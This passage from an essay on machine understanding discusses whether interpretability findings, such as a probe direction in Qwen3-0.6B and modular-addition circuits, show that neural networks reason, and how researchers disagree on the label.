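People also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but think people have a distinctive ability to notice and override them, and to look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that finding some understanding inside a model doesn't justify trusting it as much as we would trust a person who understood the same thing. This seems right for a model that answers in one step. A model that writes out its working has some chance to catch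 its own errors, and tests can measure how far that closes the gap.

### What a circuit can't settle

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the popular idea that a single direction in a network's activity separates reasoning from recall. In a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, such a direction distinguished mathematical problems from factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a simple program that used only the words in the questions was 96% accurate. The direction may therefore reflect little more than the subject of a question, and it doesn't show that the model solved the mathematical problems by reasoning.

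The direction also changed when the model received further training. Nabi compared the directions before and after on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the average was about 0.45. Researchers could still separate the two kinds of question perfectly, but only with a new direction, so an internal test of reasoning that works on one version of a model may fail on the next.

Evidence is stronger when researchers change something inside the network and correctly predict the effect, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five frequencies and Studdiford and Lupyan did with attention heads. Even then, the evidence covers only the task they tested. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same kind of sum. A circuit found in one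 network may therefore not explain how another does modular addition, and it can't tell us much about how a language model writes a proof.

Researchers can also disagree about what to call a circuit even when they agree on how it works. Beckmann and Queloz use the modular addition network as their prime example of principled understanding. Nwadike and colleagues put the same kind of delayed generalization under "comprehension", which they rank below reasoning, because it doesn't involve an explicit search through intermediate steps. They can classify it this way without disputing the rotations, the five frequencies or the effects of removing them.

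The network reasons about sums that wrap around at 113 if reasoning means taking steps that depend on a problem's structure and carry over to other problems with that structure. Denying this only because people don't add by rotating points on a circle would be mechanistic chauvinism. But if reasoning requires a search whose length depends on the problem, the network doesn't reason, and further experiments on its weights wouldn't change that.
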